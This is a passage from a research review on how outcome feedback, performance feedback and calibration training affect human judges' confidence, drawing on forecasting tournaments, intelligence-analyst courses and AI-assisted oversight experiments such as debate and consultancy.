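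On the hard slides, the average Brier score improved from 0.293 to 0.259 with performance feedback and from 0.287 to 0.233 with the lecture. The difference between these improvements was not statistically significant, but after training only the lecture group did better than 0.25, the score a student would get by answering 50% every time. An oversight researcher choosing between the two kinds of training therefore should not assume that reducing overconfidence matters more. Warning judges about their overconfidence limits the damage from confident mistakes, but judges who can't tell good arguments from bad ones still need help with that.

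### The dispute over single answers

Outcome feedback is harder to assess, partly because the experiments differ so much. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) cites a 1994 experiment by Baranski and Petrusic and a 2025 paper by Martin and Mandel for the claim that neither outcome feedback nor proper scoring rules improve calibration. Kelly and Mandel's *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* lists four studies in which outcome feedback helped: O'Connor and Lawrence (1989), Du and colleagues (2012), Callender and colleagues (2016) and Niu and Harvey (2022). It cites Foster and colleagues (2017) as contrary evidence.

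This disagreement may be partly about definitions. Kelly and Mandel define outcome feedback as the correct answers together with a total score, while Stone and Opel use the term only for information about whether a particular judgment was correct. A total score already summarizes the judge's record, so someone who thought she got 18 out of 20 questions right and learns that she got 13 can see that she was overconfident without keeping a tally. This could also help explain why Du and colleagues found no further benefit from adding performance feedback to outcome feedback.

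*The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments* (Baranski and Petrusic, 1994) reports that feedback after every trial on difficult visual tasks improved resolution, also called discrimination, but left calibration unchanged. Participants rated how likely their own answers were to be correct, so better resolution means their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly. That would help a supervisor who sorts judgments by confidence, even without better calibration.

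Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on what people expected before they saw the answers. Arkes and colleagues (1987) gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard, then told half the participants the answers. On 30 further questions, participants who had not seen the answers were overconfident, while those who had seen them tended slightly towards underconfidence. Stankov and Crawford (1997) found instead that seeing the answers to a vocabulary test increased overconfidence. Stone and Opel suggest that the people who saw the answers in the first experiment were surprised by how badly they had done, while those taking the vocabulary test presumably felt that they were doing better than they were, and so became more confident.

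Petrusic and Baranski (1997), in *Context, Feedback, and the Calibration and Resolution of Confidence in Perceptual Judgments*, varied difficulty directly by mixing moderately hard comparisons with harder ones for some participants and easier ones for others. Stone and Opel report that seeing the answers improved calibration in the group given harder comparisons but not in the group given easier ones. This fits the same explanation, since people who get many questions wrong have more chances to be surprised.

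Haddara and Rahnev (2022) note in *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* that nearly all earlier studies of how feedback affects accuracy in visual tasks had between 6 and 36 participants. They recruited 518 people for two experiments. Participants saw a grid of 49 letters for half a second, decided whether it contained more Xs or Os, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. About half, assigned at random, then learned whether they had been right. The first experiment had 330 trials in one day, and the second had 3,500 trials over a week.

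Feedback made people no better at the task, even after a week. It also made them no better at telling their correct answers from their mistakes, which conflicts with the improvement in resolution that Baranski and Petrusic found. It did reduce the tendency to favour one letter over the other, and it improved what the researchers call confidence calibration.

For that last result, Haddara and Rahnev measured calibration as a correlation across people, so a high correlation means that participants who were better at the task were also more confident. The correlation could be perfect even if every participant were 20 percentage points overconfident. After hundreds of answers, people may have learned roughly how good they were, but a four-point confidence scale cannot show whether someone who says 90% is right 90% of the time.

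| Experiment | Task | What the researchers measured | Effect of seeing the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkes and colleagues | Five deceptively hard practice questions | Overconfidence on 30 later questions | Overconfidence gave way to slight underconfidence |
| Baranski and Petrusic | Difficult visual judgments | Calibration and resolution | Better resolution, no change in calibration |
| Stankov and Crawford | Vocabulary test | Overconfidence | More overconfidence |
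| Petrusic and Baranski | Visual comparisons | Calibration | Better in a hard context, no change in an easy one |
| Haddara and Rahnev | Xs and Os in a grid | Correlation between skill and confidence | Stronger correlation |

These results are mixed on whether outcome feedback works. People seem to use the correct answers to form an impression of how well they are doing overall, and adjust their confidence to match. Whether this improves calibration depends on how accurate the impression is. A performance summary gives people figures instead, which may be why its effects have been more consistent.

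### What answers can teach about a source

Most of these laboratory experiments use unrelated questions. But a judge in an oversight experiment may answer many questions with help from the same AI system, so she can learn something about all the others from the correct answer to one.

*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) analyses mathematically when a person will expect to be well calibrated. She will expect it if she always learns the earlier outcomes. If she doesn't learn them, and has no reason to tell the events apart, she will expect it only if she considers the events independent.

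Suppose a judge has to assess 20 claims from one AI system. She thinks there is a 75% chance that the system is reliable on this subject, in which case 90% of its claims are true. Otherwise only 10% are true. The right probability for the first claim is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If she never learns any answers and the claims contain no clues, she should say 70% every time. But she knows that the share of true claims will be close to either 90% or 10%, so she expects to be badly calibrated even though she is reasoning correctly. Her probability for the second claim should rise to 87% if she learns that the first was true, and fall to 30% if she learns that it was false. After a few more answers, she would be almost certain which kind of system she is dealing with.

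She would have learned very little about her own overconfidence from the same single answer. Outcome feedback may therefore improve judgments in an oversight experiment even though it often fails with unrelated general knowledge questions. The judge would be learning about one particular system, so the improvement might disappear with another system or subject.

Kadane and Lichtenstein suspect that the many findings of overconfidence are valid despite this complication, but they suggest that efforts to train people to be well calibrated may be misplaced. As the example shows, a judge may be poorly calibrated because they lack information about the source, which practice in stating probabilities cannot supply.

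### Overcorrection and hindsight bias

Feedback can also push confidence too far down, even after only a few questions. Arkes and colleagues used five practice questions chosen to look easier than they were. A judge who gives each of her five answers 90% and gets three wrong has good reason to lower her confidence, because a calibrated judge would do that badly less than 1% of the time. But if she lowers her confidence on ordinary questions by the amount that would have been right for those five, she will be underconfident.

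People can overcorrect without any feedback on their own answers. All eight experts Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested were underconfident overall, and their calibration error was about as large as untrained people's. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concluded that the experts had been so determined to avoid overconfidence that they went too far. But the experts were rarely certain when they were wrong. They expressed 100% confidence in only 7.7% of their answers and were right on 97% of those, compared with 22.4% and 85% for untrained people.

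An underconfident supervisor wastes effort by sending correct judgments for further checking. This usually does less harm than acting on a confident error, so a researcher might accept some overcorrection. The practice questions should still resemble the study questions, since trick questions would teach judges the wrong level of confidence.

Outcome feedback can also increase overconfidence through hindsight bias, the tendency to believe, once you know how something turned out, that you knew it all along. Kelly and Mandel cite Hoch and Loewenstein (1989) for evidence of this effect. For example, a judge gives an answer a 55% chance of being right, learns that it was right, and remembers having been fairly sure. She counts it as evidence of her skill, though it was close to a guess. After a mistake, she may decide that she had nearly chosen the other answer, and so take this feedback too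 as confirming her good opinion of her own judgment.

Displaying the judge's original probability next to the correct answer prevents her from misremembering the number, but she can still think that the right answer was obvious and that she will spot the next one. A summary of her results is harder to explain away, such as a graph showing that 50 answers she rated at 90% were right only 75% of the time.

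### Learning from a cautious AI model

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* tested another kind of feedback, an AI model's probabilities. The researchers recruited 300 people online to look at images of white blood cells and state the probability that each cell was a blast. Blasts are immature cells, and an abnormally high number of them is evidence of cancer. Participants knew that half of the cells were blasts.

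1. After looking at 40 examples, participants judged 100 cells. They saw the true type of each cell next to their own probability as soon as they had answered.
2. They judged another 100 cells, and saw the prediction of an AI model after each one instead of the true type. The researchers told them that the model was about 94% accurate.
3. They judged 180 cells with no feedback and no AI predictions.

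In the second phase, three groups of 100 people saw different versions of the same model's predictions. The first group saw its original probabilities, which were too close to 50% for a model that was right 94% of the time. Its developers had trained it to predict the average probability given by human annotators, so its probabilities were about as uncertain as theirs. The second group saw probabilities that the researchers had made more extreme to match the model's true accuracy. More than 80% of these were at most 10% or at least 90%. The third group saw only the predicted label, "blast" or "non-blast".

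Calibration improved only in the group that saw the cautious probabilities. Its calibration error fell from about 0.063 in the first phase to 0.041 in the third, while the other two groups stayed around 0.065. Accuracy rose by three or four percentage points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them.

The researchers also estimated how far people's probabilities were from the right ones. They fitted a line relating the log-odds of the stated probability, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), to the log-odds that the cell really was a blast. A slope of 1 means that confidence is on the right scale, and a lower slope means that it is too extreme. In the group with the cautious model, the average slope rose from 0.29 in the first phase to 0.55 in the third, so people were still overconfident, but much less so. Ignoring a small general bias, when people said 90%, the true chance was about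 65% in the first phase and about 77% in the third.

Participants had copied the model's general level of caution, much as people in the earlier training studies had learned to avoid extreme answers, but they had not learned which cells were hard to classify. The researchers tested this by correcting each person's probabilities mathematically, which cancels out any uniform shift towards 50%. If participants had learned to be confident about the right cells, their corrected probabilities would still have become more informative. The improvement was slight and looked about the same in all three groups, including the one that had seen no probabilities. This analysis was exploratory and relied on comparing graphs, but the discrimination scores supported the same conclusion.

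Every participant saw the correct answers in the first phase, so the experiment cannot show whether those answers improved calibration. Participants were still very overconfident after seeing 100 correct answers. The group that saw only "blast" or "non-blast" then received another 100 answers, about 94% of them right, and its slope rose by only 0.05.

The researchers suggest that a well-calibrated model was no better because the more accurate a model is, the more its probabilities resemble outcome feedback. A perfect model would give every cell 0% or 100%, which amounts to showing the correct answer. As accuracy increases, calibrated probabilities therefore show a novice less about how much doubt is reasonable. The researchers also cite an experiment by Li and colleagues (2025) in which people's confidence moved towards the average confidence of the AI they worked with, and those who were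 already overconfident got worse. Oversight judges who spend weeks reading an AI system's confident arguments could drift in the same way.

Cautious probabilities helped here because the novices were far too certain, but they would probably not help everyone and might make an already underconfident judge worse. The researchers tested one visual task in one session, so they cannot say how long the improvement lasts or whether it transfers to other tasks. They also warn against secretly misreporting a model's uncertainty, and recommend keeping its accurate probabilities available alongside any version adjusted for teaching.

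The experiment also gave participants feedback based on a scoring rule. After every 50 judgments in the first two phases, they saw what chance of winning a $4 bonus their performance would have earned them. That chance was 1 minus their Brier score. Combining the average calibration error and discrimination in the first phase gives a Brier score of about 0.26, or a 74% chance of the bonus. Someone who answered 50% for every cell would have had a 75% chance.

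A participant who saw 74% could easily have thought that she was doing well. She could not tell from the figure that she would have done slightly better without looking at the cells, or that her problem was overconfidence. If she had kept the same discrimination but become perfectly calibrated, her chance would have risen only to about 80%, worth about 25 cents more. Feedback such as "When you said 90%, you were right about 65% of the time", based on the same 50 answers, would have shown her what to change.

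## Calibration training for forecasters and intelligence analysts

Forecasters and intelligence analysts state probabilities over months or years, much longer than most laboratory experiments last. Training usually makes them a little less confident, which improves their calibration if they were overconfident but can worsen it otherwise.

### Weather forecasters and bridge players

Kelly and Mandel name weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players as groups with excellent calibration, and point out that all three get prompt feedback. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained. Bridge partners who commit to winning a certain number of tricks know within minutes whether they succeeded.

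Feedback is only one of several possible explanations. Bettors who misjudge the odds lose money and may give up, and poor forecasters may move to other jobs. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that people's accuracy in one season of a forecasting tournament correlated at 0.70 with their accuracy in the next, though the measure also depended on how many questions they answered. If skill is that stable, a profession that keeps its best performers will look skilled even if none of them learned from feedback.

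These experts also have years of practice on very similar cases. A weather forecaster answers almost the same question every day, about the same place, with the same kinds of data. If it has rained on 40% of the days when she said 30%, she knows to raise those forecasts. An oversight judge who goes from a question about contract law to one about medicine has much less reason to think her record on the first applies to the second.

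Prompt feedback doesn't guarantee good calibration either. Kelly and Mandel cite Keren's 1987 bridge study as an example of good calibration, but *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) cites it as an example of overconfidence. Both can be right if the overconfident players were the less experienced ones, who learn their results as quickly as experts do. Foster and colleagues (2017) found that students were still overconfident after 13 exams in the same class.

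Philip Tetlock's long-term survey of political experts, published in 2005, found persistent overconfidence. Moore and colleagues note that these experts lacked prompt, clear feedback, but that they also lacked incentives for accuracy, training in the use of probabilities, and practice. Comparing them with weather forecasters therefore cannot show which of these mattered.

### A forecasting tournament with random assignment

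From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government agency, ran a tournament in which research groups competed to forecast world events. One group, the Good Judgment Project, did so well that after two years the agency stopped funding the other four. Moore and colleagues analysed the project's first three years, in which 2,860 people made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions, such as whether a particular cardinal would be the next pope. A question stayed open for 114 days on average, and people could revise their forecasts until it closed.

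The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive training or not. The training took an hour and came before the first forecast. It had four parts:

- Find out how often similar events have happened in the past.
- Average several opinions, including your own at different times.
- Use mathematical or statistical models where they fit.
- Watch for biases, including both overconfidence and excessive caution.

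Trained forecasters also took a quiz in which they stated their confidence in each answer and then received feedback on their accuracy. An earlier paper, *Psychological strategies for winning a geopolitical forecasting tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014), covers the first two years and reports benefits from training, teams and "tracking", which meant putting the most accurate forecasters together in elite teams. Unlike training and teams, tracking depended on people's earlier results.

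For each forecast, Moore and colleagues compared the probability of the outcome that the person thought most likely with how often such outcomes occurred.

| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

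Moore and colleagues call the training "astoundingly effective" because one hour of it halved overconfidence over the following year. The absolute reduction was 2.3 percentage points among people who worked alone. Most of this came from a 1.4-point fall in confidence, and the rest from a 0.8-point rise in accuracy. Overconfidence fell by about as much among people who worked in teams, but that reduction was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

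Teams had a different effect, raising accuracy by about two points and confidence by about one. Members could share information and criticise each other's reasoning for months. Carro and colleagues' participants, whose accuracy hardly changed after a discussion, had only one session, so they could not look for new evidence between meetings.

Overconfidence varied widely between individuals. Among people who worked alone, its standard deviation was 9.4 points without training and 9.7 points with it. If it followed a normal distribution, about a third of the untrained forecasters and two fifths of the trained ones were underconfident. Part of this spread is due to chance, since many people answered few questions. But training changed the average without reducing the spread, which should have shrunk if each person had learned to correct her own error. The exception was trained teams, whose standard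 deviation was only 7.3 points.

Despite random assignment, the trained group may have been slightly more persistent. The analysis included everyone who made at least one forecast, but people assigned to training had to finish it before forecasting, so the results left out anyone who gave up partway through.

### Separating training from scores and outcomes

Every group in the tournament received scores and could find out what had happened, so the tournament shows the effect of adding training to feedback but not the effect of feedback itself.

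| What forecasters received | Who received it | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| One hour of training | Randomly chosen people | The effect of the whole package, including the quiz with feedback |
| A team | Randomly chosen people | The effect of the whole package, including advice on working together |
| Brier scores and a leaderboard | Everyone | Nothing, because there was no group without them |
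| Outcomes of closed questions | Everyone | Nothing, for the same reason |

Even untrained people working alone were overconfident by only 4.3 points. Moore and colleagues contrast the tournament results with a 9-point estimate from a review of earlier studies. Seeing scores and outcomes may have helped produce the lower figure, but so may several other features of the tournament. Forecasters had to divide 100% among all the possible outcomes, which reduced inflated probabilities in other studies. They could skip questions they knew little about, and most spent several hours a week on research. Judges in oversight experiments usually have to answer every question they are given, using only the evidence the protocol provides.

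The benefits of training and teams did not change over time, which suggests that an hour of training can have a lasting effect. It also suggests that untrained forecasters did not gradually learn from scores and outcomes what the others had learned at the start, because the gap would then have narrowed. This evidence is indirect, though, since both groups could have learned equally fast from their feedback.

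Untrained forecasters would have struggled to notice their overconfidence in any case. The average forecaster answered 65 questions with about 65% confidence. Over that many questions, chance alone would typically move her share of correct answers by about 6 percentage points in either direction, more than the 4.3 points of overconfidence she needed to notice. Outcomes also often arrived months after the first forecast. The researchers did not calculate scores until ten questions had closed, and the average Brier score they then reported did not show overconfidence separately.

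Average confidence rose from 59.0% in the first month to 76.4% in the last month of the third year, while accuracy rose from 57.0% to 76.1%. The questions also changed over that period, so these figures alone don't establish steady learning. When Moore and colleagues followed individual questions towards their closing dates, confidence and accuracy rose together as people learned, mostly about the events themselves, and a small gap between the two remained.

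Moore and colleagues also compare the tournament's forecasts with professional meteorologists' rain forecasts, which had an average Brier score of 0.13. The tournament forecasts scored 0.14 in a question's last week and 0.10 on its last day. These scores are impressive but weak evidence of equally good calibration, because a Brier score also depends on how predictable the events are, and many political questions are nearly settled by their last day.

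Overconfidence was worst at the top of the scale. Forecasters claimed to be certain in 7.8% of their forecasts, but only 84% of those came true, compared with 90% of forecasts made with 95% confidence. This drop in accuracy appeared in all four groups, and claims of certainty were especially unreliable when made soon after a question opened. Michael and colleagues' judges had a similar problem with their most confident answers. Oversight researchers could reasonably warn judges about claims of certainty in particular, instead of asking them to be less confident about everything.

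Forecasters overestimated how often they would be right, even though they tended to think they knew less than other forecasters. In the second year, they placed themselves in one of five equal groups by expertise on each question. Accurate ratings would have averaged 3, but theirs averaged 2.44. These ratings also had little to do with their accuracy or calibration, so asking judges how much they know about a subject is no substitute for checking their probabilities.

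### Short training for new forecasters

Karvetski and colleagues used the same tournament to study how training affects written reasoning. They had an AI model, GPT-4o, score forecasters' explanations for 60 patterns, such as using statistics, relying on gut feeling or oversimplifying. They mostly study how these patterns relate to accuracy, but in an appendix they use the random assignment of training to compare 214 trained and 199 untrained people who were new to the tournament in its second, third or fourth season.

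Trained forecasters wrote longer explanations than untrained ones, averaging 42.5 words versus 29.0. With length held constant, they also scored higher on five patterns that the training had taught, including statistical reasoning and the use of facts. They scored lower on gut feeling and oversimplification, but these differences were not statistically significant after correction for the number of patterns tested.

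Trained forecasters were no more accurate on average than untrained ones. Karvetski and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing each person's Brier scores with other people's on the same questions, in standard deviations. The trained group averaged −0.12 and the untrained group −0.13. In the second season, trained forecasters did better by a wider margin (−0.07 against −0.46), but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15), and the difference was small in the two later seasons.

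This result is compatible with the benefits Moore and colleagues found. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −0.2 to +0.2 standard deviations. Moore and colleagues found that accuracy improved by 0.8 points for people working alone, which is less than 0.1 standard deviations and too small for the reanalysis to detect. The reanalysis also didn't measure calibration separately. Training could have reduced overconfidence by two points while barely changing Brier scores, because even a uniform excess of 4.3 points adds only 0.0018 to a Brier score.

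In the fourth season, forecasters rated how useful some of their peers' explanations were. The ratings correlated at only 0.07 with the accuracy of the accompanying forecast, but at 0.62 with the square root of the explanation's word count. Length had almost no relationship with accuracy. In a later study with different questions and raters, ratings correlated more strongly with accuracy, at 0.19, but raters again favoured long explanations. Training that leads judges to write more could therefore impress people who review their explanations without improving their judgments.

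Ratings were more informative when the researchers averaged them over many explanations by the same person. These averages correlated with the person's accuracy at 0.40 in the tournament and 0.33 in the later study. This gives some support to Khan and colleagues' decision to select judges partly for the quality of their explanations, provided each candidate writes enough of them.

### A calibration course for intelligence analysts

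Kelly and Mandel tested a commercial online course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The course takes three to four hours and includes six practice tests with a total of 100 true-or-false questions and 100 interval questions. For a true-or-false question, the analyst gives an answer and a confidence between 50% and 100%. For an interval question, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth, she gives a range that she is 90% sure contains the true value.

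After each test, the analysts saw the correct answers next to their own, along with reports comparing their performance with the goal and with that of earlier trainees. They therefore received both outcome and performance feedback. The course also taught two techniques:

- **Equivalent bet.** The analyst imagines choosing between two ways to win $1,000. She can bet that her answer is right, or spin a wheel whose chance of winning equals her stated confidence. If she prefers to bet on her answer, she should raise her confidence. If she prefers the wheel, she should lower it.
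- **Premortem.** She assumes that her answer is wrong, thinks of reasons why, and adjusts it.

Kelly and Mandel gave the analysts a separate test about a week before the course and another about two days after it. Each test had 20 true-or-false questions and 20 interval questions about the populations of large cities. The approximate figures below are derived from the published averages and test statistics. An interval counts as correct if it contains the true population.

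| Questions | Correct before and after | Average confidence before and after | Overconfidence before and after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | about 40% → 75% | 90%, fixed by the task | about +50 → +15 |
| True or false | 80% → 76% | about 70% → 62% | about −10 → −14 |

The analysts' intervals were far too narrow before the course and much better after it. On the true-or-false questions, the analysts were already underconfident, and the course made this worse (p = 0.003). The course would have looked highly effective if Kelly and Mandel had tested only the intervals, and harmful if they had tested only the true-or-false questions.

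They conclude that the course made analysts more cautious without making them better at judging how much they knew. Better self-knowledge should have lowered confidence where it was too high and raised it where it was too low. The course content fits this explanation. Trainees were warned that most people are overconfident, told to start with extremely wide intervals, and asked to imagine being wrong but never being right. The course's tables showed two degrees of overconfidence but only one of underconfidence.

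Kelly and Mandel also found that analysts who improved more on one task did not improve more on the other. They take this as further evidence against a general gain in self-knowledge, but it also counts against a single shift towards caution. If the course had made some analysts more cautious than others, those analysts should have changed most on both tasks. The analysts may instead have learned two separate habits, widening their intervals and avoiding high confidence. Or the improvements may be correlated, but 20 questions per task were too few to show it.

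The study had no control group that took the two tests without the course, so it can't rule out that practice with the format changed analysts' answers. The second set of true-or-false questions may also have been slightly harder, although Kelly and Mandel had matched the sets using results from earlier participants. The fall in accuracy from 80% to 76% was just short of statistical significance. If the fall was real, some loss of confidence was justified, but confidence fell by about twice as much as accuracy.

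It is also unclear why the analysts began underconfident. Kelly and Mandel suggest that underconfidence is a professional habit. More than 2,000 forecasts by Canadian analysts in earlier research were also underconfident, and related work found the tendency strongest when analysts were under the most pressure to account for their judgments. But the questions may have been easy for them. People tend to be underconfident on easy questions, and the analysts got 80% right before the course, compared with about 69% for earlier participants. Either way, if the analysts were also underconfident on the course's practice questions, the feedback should have shown them the problem.

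The feedback may have been too noisy for that. The course told trainees they were not yet calibrated if their expected and actual scores on 20 true-or-false questions differed by more than two. A perfectly calibrated person who is 75% confident in every answer would fail this test about 19% of the time. Someone equally confident who is right only 65% of the time would pass about 59% of the time. A trainee who has been warned several times about overconfidence and then fails by chance may well lower her confidence further. Oversight researchers who train judges on short practice tests could create the same problem.

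### Judges who choose between two answers

In most oversight experiments, judges choose between two answers, so the analysts' true-or-false results are more relevant than their interval results. An analyst can express caution by widening an interval as far as she likes, but a judge with two options cannot sensibly go below 50% confidence in her choice, because she should then choose the other answer. If she becomes more cautious in general, all her judgments move towards 50%, including those in which she had good reason to be confident.

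Suppose a supervisor accepts judgments with at least 80% confidence and sends the others for checking. A calibrated judge rates 40 judgments at 85% and 60 at 60%, so the supervisor accepts the first 40. The judge then takes a course that lowers all her ratings by 8 points, roughly the fall among the analysts. Her most confident judgments are now rated 77%, so the supervisor sends all 100 for checking, even though she is as accurate as before and ranks her judgments in the same order. Lowering the threshold to 72% would get the same 40 accepted again, but the supervisor would need an answer key to know that.

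Some judges in past experiments were underconfident and others were overconfident. Khan and colleagues' judges were underconfident in debates, so training against overconfidence would probably have worsened their calibration. Below 90% confidence, Michael and colleagues' judges tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies, so making all of them more cautious would have improved calibration in consultancy and worsened it in much of debate. Giving every judge this training would therefore reduce debate's measured advantage in calibration, even though it might seem fair to both protocols.

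Before training judges, researchers need to know whether judges are overconfident or underconfident under each protocol and at each level of confidence. They can measure this by pooling practice judgments from several judges. Feedback can then correct errors in either direction, such as "Answers rated 95% were right 88% of the time, and answers rated 70% were right 80% of the time." Kelly and Mandel suggest varying the difficulty of questions in both training and testing. If judges have learned to recognise what they know, their confidence should rise on questions where it was too low, whereas it will fall on those questions too if they have only become more cautious.

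## Accuracy, judging strategy and trust in the AI

Besides learning how confident to be, judges who see correct answers can work out which arguments deserve weight, how often an adviser is wrong, and which answers a question writer tends to mark as correct. All of this can raise their accuracy in an experiment, but some of it is true only in that experiment.

A judge who sees that her answer was wrong still has to work out why. Michael and colleagues reviewed the all-human sessions that judges had got wrong and labelled the causes, often several per session. In 38% of the mistaken debates, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater. In 29%, the dishonest debater had exploited a false intuition of the judge's, and in 13% the judge had relied on superficial features of the debaters' behaviour. In the mistaken consultancies, the most common problem (52%) was that the judge failed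 to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A judge who learns only the correct answer could blame any of these causes, or something unrelated to her mistake.

### Which lessons carry over

Some lessons should help a judge with almost any question, while others are facts about one set of questions or one adviser.

| What the judge learns | Where it should help |
|---|---|
| Let both debaters reply before deciding | Almost any debate |
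| Ask a consultant for evidence against his own answer | Many consultancies, but less so with a better liar |
| Vote against a debater caught in a lie | Debates between skilled debaters |
| The consultant is wrong half the time | Experiments that use the same rate |
| How the question writer tends to read an ambiguous question | Questions by the same writer |

The rule about lies is hard to classify as a lesson, because how much a judge should trust it depends on who is debating. Michael and colleagues did not tell judges to punish lies heavily, but judges usually decided against a debater they had caught in an obvious one. This sometimes misled them, because honest debaters also misread the story, and at least one lied on purpose, thinking it would help. In 8% of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had caught the honest debater saying something false. The researchers expect the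 rule to work better with stronger debaters, who would make fewer such mistakes.

### A consultant who is wrong half the time

In Michael and colleagues' consultancies, the consultant had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. The researchers chose this rate so that the judge would start with no reason to favour either answer, as in a debate. They point out that an AI system trained on human ratings may be right more than half the time.

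A judge who sees the correct answers can quickly learn how often the consultant is right. After 20 consultancies, she will typically have seen about ten in which the consultant was wrong. If the consultant were right 90% of the time, she would see six or more wrong ones only about 1% of the time. She needs to see far more answers to notice that she is moderately overconfident.

A judge's decisions should depend on how often consultants are right. Suppose a consultant dodges a question, which is three times as likely if he is defending the wrong answer. If consultants are right half the time, the chance that this one is right falls to 25%, and the judge should reject his answer. If they are right 90% of the time, the odds that he is right fall from 9:1 to 3:1, which is still a 75% chance, so she should accept it. A judge who has learned from the revealed answers that consultants are wrong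 half the time will therefore reject too many answers from a more reliable adviser.

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. Judges were right in 74% of human consultancies overall, so if half of the consultants were honest, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with the honest ones. If 90% of consultants had been honest and judges had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have been about 85%. Believing every consultant would have given them 90%.

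### Reaching 90% by always agreeing

If a judge who is right 70% of the time on her own always agrees with an AI system that is right 90% of the time, her accuracy rises to 90%. An experiment that compares her accuracy with and without the system would show a gain of 20 percentage points, although she caught none of the system's errors.

The table compares this strategy with two others over 100 questions with two options each. The judge who uses her own knowledge is certain of 40 answers and would guess the other 60, so she would average 70% accuracy alone. She defers to the AI system only on those 60. For simplicity, the system is right on 90% of each group.

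| Strategy | AI errors caught, out of 10 | Correct AI answers rejected, out of 90 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agree | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Use own knowledge, otherwise agree | 4 | 0 | 94% |
| Examine every answer | 5 | 8 | 87% |

The judge who examines every answer catches the most errors but has the lowest accuracy, because she also rejects eight correct answers. The judge who relies on her own knowledge does better than either she or the system could alone. However, she catches errors only on questions she could have answered without help, and none on the 60 questions where she needs an overseer's skills.

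Seeing the correct answers can encourage a judge to defer to the system. If her errors and the system's are independent, they will disagree on 34 of the 100 questions, and the system will be right on 27 of those. She learns that she is usually wrong when they disagree, and deferring improves her score. But if she later works with a system that is right only 60% of the time on harder questions, always agreeing with it will give her a score of 60% too, and she won't be able to tell from her own verdicts that accuracy has dropped.

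Recchia and colleagues suspect that something like this explains part of a well-known success by Bowman and colleagues, who found that people working with an AI model did better on exam questions than either people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed 399 of these attempts and found that people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.52 messages, compared with 5.60 for those who answered incorrectly (p = 0.013). Each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of being right, and people did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

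One would expect this if people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. The number of messages had no clear relationship with accuracy on the questions about long stories. Participants had too little time to read those stories, so they could rarely have known the answer themselves.

The evidence is only suggestive. People probably ask more about hard questions, so wrong answers could be more common in long conversations even if every message helped. The comparison also cannot show whether people learned to defer by seeing the correct answers, which Bowman and colleagues revealed after each judgment. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the strategy "likely contributed" to the results.

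Their own experiments used questions that few participants could answer from memory. In the preliminary experiment, people who questioned the model without first reading arguments for both answers were significantly less accurate than the model alone (p = 0.003). The accuracy of those who had read the arguments did not differ significantly from the model's. In a longer version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues report that reading both arguments improved participants' accuracy on questions the model got wrong, although this improvement was not visible in overall accuracy.

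For the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers and gave each 48 questions over several weeks. Participants stated a probability, read GPT-4's answer, revised their probability, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

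The list did not improve participants' accuracy. Those who received it were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, while GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict that answer, and one wrote that the only possible conclusion was that the AI was correct.

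Finding no contrary evidence was a poor reason for the judges to be confident. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, specialists judged that only 39% of its suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A judge who was shown the correct answers might learn that finding no contrary evidence is weak evidence that GPT-4 is right. She might also learn that GPT-4 was right on three quarters of the questions and stop searching, which would barely change her accuracy and save 20 minutes per question.

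Participants had not deferred completely to GPT-4, since their confidence moved less towards its answer when that answer was wrong. To tell partial checking from deference, researchers need to report accuracy separately for questions the AI gets right and questions it gets wrong. They can do this with an answer key that the judges never see. Recchia and colleagues also recommend comparing protocols with open consultancy, in which the AI argues for the answer it considers correct instead of an assigned one. They knew of no published test with human judges and a leading AI model in which a protocol had outperformed open consultancy.

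### Trust without correct answers

People who have no correct answers to check an adviser against can compare its advice with their own beliefs. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested this by asking people to predict whether participants in speed dating events wanted to see their dates again. Each person made a prediction, saw a model's prediction, and then made a final one.

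In an experiment with 301 people, participants first saw 20 cases on which most people felt sure of their answer, though they were not always right. Depending on the group, the model agreed with the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases. Its accuracy was 70% in every group, and nobody received feedback. All groups then saw the same model predictions on ten cases about which people tend to be unsure.

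People relied more on the model if it had agreed with them more often. When their own prediction on the later cases differed from the model's, those in the high-agreement group switched to its answer more often than those in the low-agreement group, by about half a standard deviation (p = 0.004). The high-agreement group also followed the model more when it was wrong. People had in effect judged the model against their own confident beliefs, so they would have come to trust a model that shared their mistakes.

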